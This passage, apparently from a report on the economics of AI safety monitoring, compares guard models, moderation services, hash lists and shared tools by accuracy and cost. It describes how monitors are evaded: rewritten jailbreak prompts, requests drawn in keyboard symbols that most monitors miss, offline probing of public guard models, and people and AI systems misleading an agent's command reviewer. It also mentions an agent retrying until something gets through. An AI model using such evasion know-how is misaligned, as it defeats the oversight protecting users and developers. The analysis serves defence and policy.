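| OpenAI's free moderation service | 74.1% | 2.3% | 69.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% | 2.0% | 82.3% |
| ShieldGemma (Google), 2 billion parameters | 18.3% | 0.0% | 18.0% |

The Qwen3Guard figures are for its strict setting, which treats "controversial" text as harmful. On the looser setting, the larger version caught only 82.3% of harmful requests. On the strict setting, it did as well as the best general-purpose models, so a small firm can download a monitor that no other model clearly beats on this test.

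Waibl and colleagues' test was easier than real traffic because it left out borderline requests, such as ambiguous questions about hacking. It also included too few harmless requests to measure a low false positive rate. A monitor that flags none of 300 harmless requests could still have an actual false positive rate of 1.3%, or 13,000 wrong flags per million harmless requests.

Shared monitors did worse on disguised requests. All five specialized detectors the team tested on jailbreaks flagged more than a quarter of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak. Lakera Guard, one of the five, caught 95.3% of attacks but flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts. GPT-5.2 caught about 90% of attacks and flagged 16% of the harmless prompts, at a cost of roughly $1 per 1,000 prompts. By comparison, running the larger Qwen3Guard on ordinary requests costs less than half a cent per 1,000 when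 the chip processes many at once.

Specialized detectors did much better against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read. A small public model called PIGuard caught 92.1% of these attacks and flagged only 0.3% of harmless texts.

A small guard model may not be enough for products that also handle images and sound. In *Omni-UBench* (2026), the best specialized guard model had 7 billion parameters and scored 67.1 on safety, while a general-purpose model with 30 billion scored 87.2.

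### Checking a billion tokens a month

Suppose a start-up handles a million exchanges a month, each with a 300-token question and a 700-token answer. That is a billion tokens, for which Claude Opus 5.5 would cost about $15,000. The start-up could check them in several ways:

| Method | Monthly price |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard on a chip rented all month | $1,095 |
| Llama Guard 4, paid by the token | $200 |
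| gpt-oss-safeguard, paid by the token | about $200 |
| Google's Model Armor | $100 |
| Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, one filter | $750 |
| Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety | $1,900 or more |
| OpenAI's moderation service | free |

The first price is for an A100, an older Nvidia chip that Waibl and colleagues rented for $1.50 an hour. Based on their measurements, the larger Qwen3Guard would need the chip for only 8 to 32 hours to read a billion tokens, costing $13 to $48. But the start-up has to rent the chip for the whole month, because users expect an answer at any hour. Renting therefore turns a variable cost into a fixed one, and a month's rent would cover more than 20 billion tokens. Keeping the server running also takes staff time. A tenth of the time of an engineer paid $250,000 a year would add about $2,100 a month, twice the chip's rent.

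Paying by the token avoids both costs. The cloud company Together AI charges $0.20 per million tokens to run Llama Guard 4. The estimate for gpt-oss-safeguard is based on a policy of 1,000 tokens and 200 tokens of reasoning for each exchange, at $0.07 per million tokens read and $0.30 per million written.

Google Cloud's *Model Armor* lists a price of $0.10 per million tokens after the first 2 million each month. Amazon bills by the text unit, which is up to 1,000 characters. In December 2024 it cut the price of its content filter by 80%, to $0.15 per 1,000 units (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024)). At about four characters per token, the question counts as two units and the answer as three, so the filter costs $750 per million exchanges. A second filter, for topics the customer wants to forbid, would cost another $750. Prices also vary by region. AWS's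 *Amazon Bedrock pricing*, a price list in euros, lists about €0.26 per 1,000 units for each of these filters.

Microsoft's price is less certain. Turbo360's guide to cloud costs gives $0.38 per 1,000 records of up to 1,000 characters each, while the figure in Waibl and colleagues' paper implies about twice as much. In the paper's single test run, Microsoft's service caught at least 88% of requests involving hate speech, sexual content, self-harm or harm to children, but only 7% of those about hacking. Developers who buy a check still have to find out whether it covers the harms that matter for their product.

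OpenAI's free service limits how much text a customer can send. The start-up's billion tokens a month average 23,000 a minute. OpenAI's *omni-moderation* lists limits of 20,000 tokens a minute for the second of five paid tiers and 50,000 for the third. If traffic at busy times were five times the average, the start-up would need the fourth tier. Customers move up by spending more on OpenAI's API, so the free service suits those who already buy OpenAI's models. In the forum thread *Rate limits for omni-moderation based on tier?*, a developer who had reached a daily limit offered to pay for more checks, but no paid option was available.

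The service's scores can also arrive too late. When an application shows an answer word by word, OpenAI delivers the scores only once the answer is complete, and the user may have read it by then.

Wrong flags can cost far more than the checks. If the free service flags 2.3% of harmless exchanges, as it did in the test, the start-up gets about 23,000 wrong flags a month. If a person spent one minute on each, at our earlier estimate of 93 cents a minute, the reviews would cost about $21,000. A monitor that wrongly flagged only 0.3% would reduce this to $2,800, so it would easily be worth paying for.

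If the start-up used the much cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5, the model would cost about $380 a month, and Amazon's filter would cost twice that.

Haiku could also serve as the monitor for about $200 a month, so hosted services save little on computation. Their main advantage is that someone else has already written the rules and trained the classifier.

### Published filters and public computing

A published filter can save a developer the experiments needed to choose one. EleutherAI has released the code for *Deep Ignorance* and 18 models, including some trained with filters of three strengths. According to EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, using the weakest filter in both stages of training lowered the score on a test of dangerous biology from 43.0% to 38.0%. The medium filter lowered it to 35.3% and the strictest to 35.4%. Another developer can therefore see that the strictest filter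 adds little over the medium one on this test, without paying about $47,000 for each training run.

Sharing the filtered data would also save the cost of running the filter, but we estimate that at only about $8,600. It could also be dangerous, because if the unfiltered collection is public, anyone can compare the two and extract exactly the documents the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues could be fairly open because the knowledge they filtered was a stand-in for more dangerous material. They add that companies have other reasons to keep their methods secret, including competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits.

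Research like this needs computing that small organizations can't easily afford. The cloud company CoreWeave donated the chips for developing the filters, and tests of whether further training could undo the filtering ran on Isambard, a British public research computer. Britain's AI Security Institute helped fund the comparison by Waibl and colleagues.

Public money helps most when it funds one-off work of this kind, because every developer can use the results. Subsidizing the running of monitors would help less, because we estimated that the cheapest checks cost a start-up about $30,000 a year to run, a tenth of its fixed costs. The subsidy would also have to grow with the start-up's traffic, and research computers are not designed to serve customers around the clock.

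### Lists of known threats

Some harmful material is a copy of material somebody has already found. A program can turn an image into a short code, called a hash, so that slightly altered copies produce similar codes. A platform can then compare each upload with a list of codes from known images, which takes very little computation and doesn't require the platform to hold the illegal images.

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain maintain such lists for images of child abuse. For terrorist images and videos, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, runs a database that its members share.

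Lists are less useful against jailbreaks, because attackers can easily change the wording. Waibl and colleagues used a tool that combines 148 ways of rewriting a prompt to turn eleven requests into 9,069 different prompts. Developers can train and test monitors on a shared collection of such prompts, but a monitor that only matched exact copies would miss most new ones.

A small platform also needs software to use these lists and act on the results. ROOST, a non-profit that OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox set up with $27 million in 2025, gives such software away. *Meet Coop V.0* describes how ROOST's Coop tool works with Meta's free hash-matching program. Coop sends suspicious material to human reviewers and files reports with NCMEC.

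ROOST's *Coop 1.0* cites an unnamed company with tens of millions of users that expects to save about 95% of its yearly spending on safety tools. This is one customer's estimate, published in the maker's announcement, and the spending probably excludes reviewers' pay. ROOST's other main tool, Osprey, applies human-written rules to events on a platform. Discord built and donated it, and it processes more than 50 million events a day at platforms such as Bluesky, according to ROOST's *Introducing Osprey V1.0*.

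In November 2026 ROOST also announced a study of how accurately existing tools detect child abuse material. The results could be especially useful to small platforms, which can't lawfully collect such images to run their own tests.

The Frontier Model Forum deals with threats to AI models themselves. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum has published reports on safety practices and supported outside research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Anyone can read the reports, but only members take part in the agreement, and they are among the largest companies in the industry. A small developer may therefore learn about a new attack later than the members do.

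### Shared code and records for agents

OpenAI has published the code and policy for Auto-review, the monitor in its coding agent. The policy tells the reviewer which actions to block, such as sending secrets to an untrusted website. OpenAI says a company can replace the part about the organization and keep the rest. The company can also copy design details that took experience to work out. For example, the system stops the agent after three refusals in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews, so that the agent can't keep trying until something gets through.

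The company still has to pay for a model to do the reviewing. If it chooses a cheaper model than the one OpenAI tested, it also has to measure the errors again.

Agents' records are harder to share because each system writes them differently. In July 2026 Srikumar and Nguyen proposed a common format that would list which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed. The format would include, from the start, rules on who may read the records and for how long.

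A common format would save engineering work. If ten agent systems and ten monitoring products each had their own format, connecting every system to every product would take 100 converters. With one shared format, each would need only one, or 20 in total. Small monitoring firms would gain most, because they could support all ten systems with one converter instead of ten. The format is still only a proposal, and the two writers expect industry-wide agreement to take time.

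The format wouldn't give anyone access to the records. A bank's records contain its customers' financial details, so the bank can't simply share them with a competitor to help train a better monitor. For similar reasons, developers will probably keep most real cases of dangerous actions private.

### Why developers can't share everything

Probes are the hardest monitors to share because each one works only with the model it was trained on. *PGuard* (2026) compares several probes, including ones for Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. A developer running one of these open-weight models could use the matching probe, although further training may change the model's activations enough to make the probe less accurate. Other developers can reuse only the design and the labelled examples, but these account for most of the cost.

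Even prompts don't transfer reliably between models. Waibl and colleagues tested the same three prompts for spotting harmful requests on four general-purpose models. A longer prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 74.5% to 84.5% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 93.9% to 86.1%. Each developer therefore has to test a shared prompt on its own monitor.

Popular monitors also create a shared weakness. If 100 companies use the same one, an attack that gets past it may work at all 100. Using different monitors helps only if they make different mistakes, but they sometimes make the same ones. When Waibl and colleagues drew the letters of harmful requests with keyboard symbols, 17 of the 19 monitors they tested missed more than half of the requests.

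On the other hand, a company that runs a monitor for many customers can fix it for all of them at once, though some of the maintenance stays with the customer. AWS updates its filters automatically but advises customers to keep testing them. OpenAI warns that customers who set their own thresholds may need to adjust them after an upgrade.

Attackers can study a public guard model on their own computers, where nobody can see them or close their account. At the cost Waibl and colleagues measured, testing a million short prompts against the larger Qwen3Guard would take about $4 of chip time. A prompt that gets past the guard would still have to get the guarded model to answer. A developer can make this attack harder by training its copy further on private examples, but that adds back some of the cost that sharing saved. Auto-review's public policy carries a similar risk, and Trębacz and colleagues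 found during testing that people and AI systems could mislead the reviewer into approving some commands.

Competitors that cooperate also have to consider antitrust law. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A list of known jailbreaks is similar information. It would be riskier for the leading laboratories to agree on which requests to refuse, what to charge for monitoring or when to release a model, because this could limit what customers can buy.

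### Does concentration move to the monitors?

A start-up that uses Google's or Amazon's monitor saves money but depends on a company that may also compete with it. The provider can raise the price, change the limits or withdraw the service, and it receives what the start-up's customers write.

Public guard models limit this power, at least for text. A chip that costs $1,095 a month and checks 20 billion tokens in that time costs about 5 cents per million tokens, half of Google's price. A new firm could therefore rent a few chips and offer Qwen3Guard as a service. Customers can also switch services fairly easily, because the services take ordinary text. Google's and Amazon's both work with other companies' models.

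A monitor that comes free with another product is harder to compete with. Google Cloud includes Model Armor in its Gemini Enterprise subscription, and gives subscribers to its main security product 3 billion tokens of checks a month. OpenAI offers its service for free. A firm that sells only monitors has no other revenue to cover their cost, so its monitors need to be clearly better or to cover harms that the free services miss. Many small developers will most likely get their basic checks from companies that already sell them models or cloud computing.

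This would matter less for prices than for dependence. In the example with Opus 5.5, Google's and Amazon's checks cost between 1% and 5% as much as the model, so doubling their price would hardly affect the total cost. Suddenly losing the monitor would be worse, particularly for a start-up whose contracts require one. A downloaded guard model is a good backup because no supplier can cut off access to it.

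Other monitors are harder to replace. OpenAI offers its classifier for child abuse images only to organizations it approves. Few companies can legally obtain the images needed to train a competing classifier, so a handful of providers will probably always dominate this kind of check.

### The costs that remain

To see how much sharing could save, we can return to the fixed costs we estimated earlier for one area of harm. The reduced figures are guesses, in thousands of dollars a year:

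| Cost | What others can provide | Start-up | Mid-sized developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and labels | Public policies and labelled examples | 50 → 25 | 700 → 500 |
| Building and updating monitors | Guard models, hosted services, published designs | 125 → 50 | 1,750 → 875 |
| Red-teaming | Collections of known attacks | 15 → 15 | 520 → 520 |
| Human review | Software such as Coop | 50 → 50 | 500 → 500 |
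| Secure logs | A common format | 25 → 20 | 250 → 200 |
| Outside audits | Public tests to compare results with | 50 → 50 | 300 → 300 |
| Total | | 315 → 210 | 4,020 → 2,895 |

Sharing would cut the start-up's fixed costs by a third, from 16% to about 10% of its computing budget, and the mid-sized developer's by a little over a quarter. Even if shared tools removed the first two costs, the start-up's fixed costs would still be 7% of its budget.

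Nearly half of the start-up's remaining oversight cost goes to reviewers and auditors. Reviewers have to know the product and its customers, and auditors have to examine the monitor as the company uses it. Red-teaming doesn't get much cheaper either, because a shared monitor is most likely to catch attacks that are already known, and the developer still has to pay people to look for new ones.
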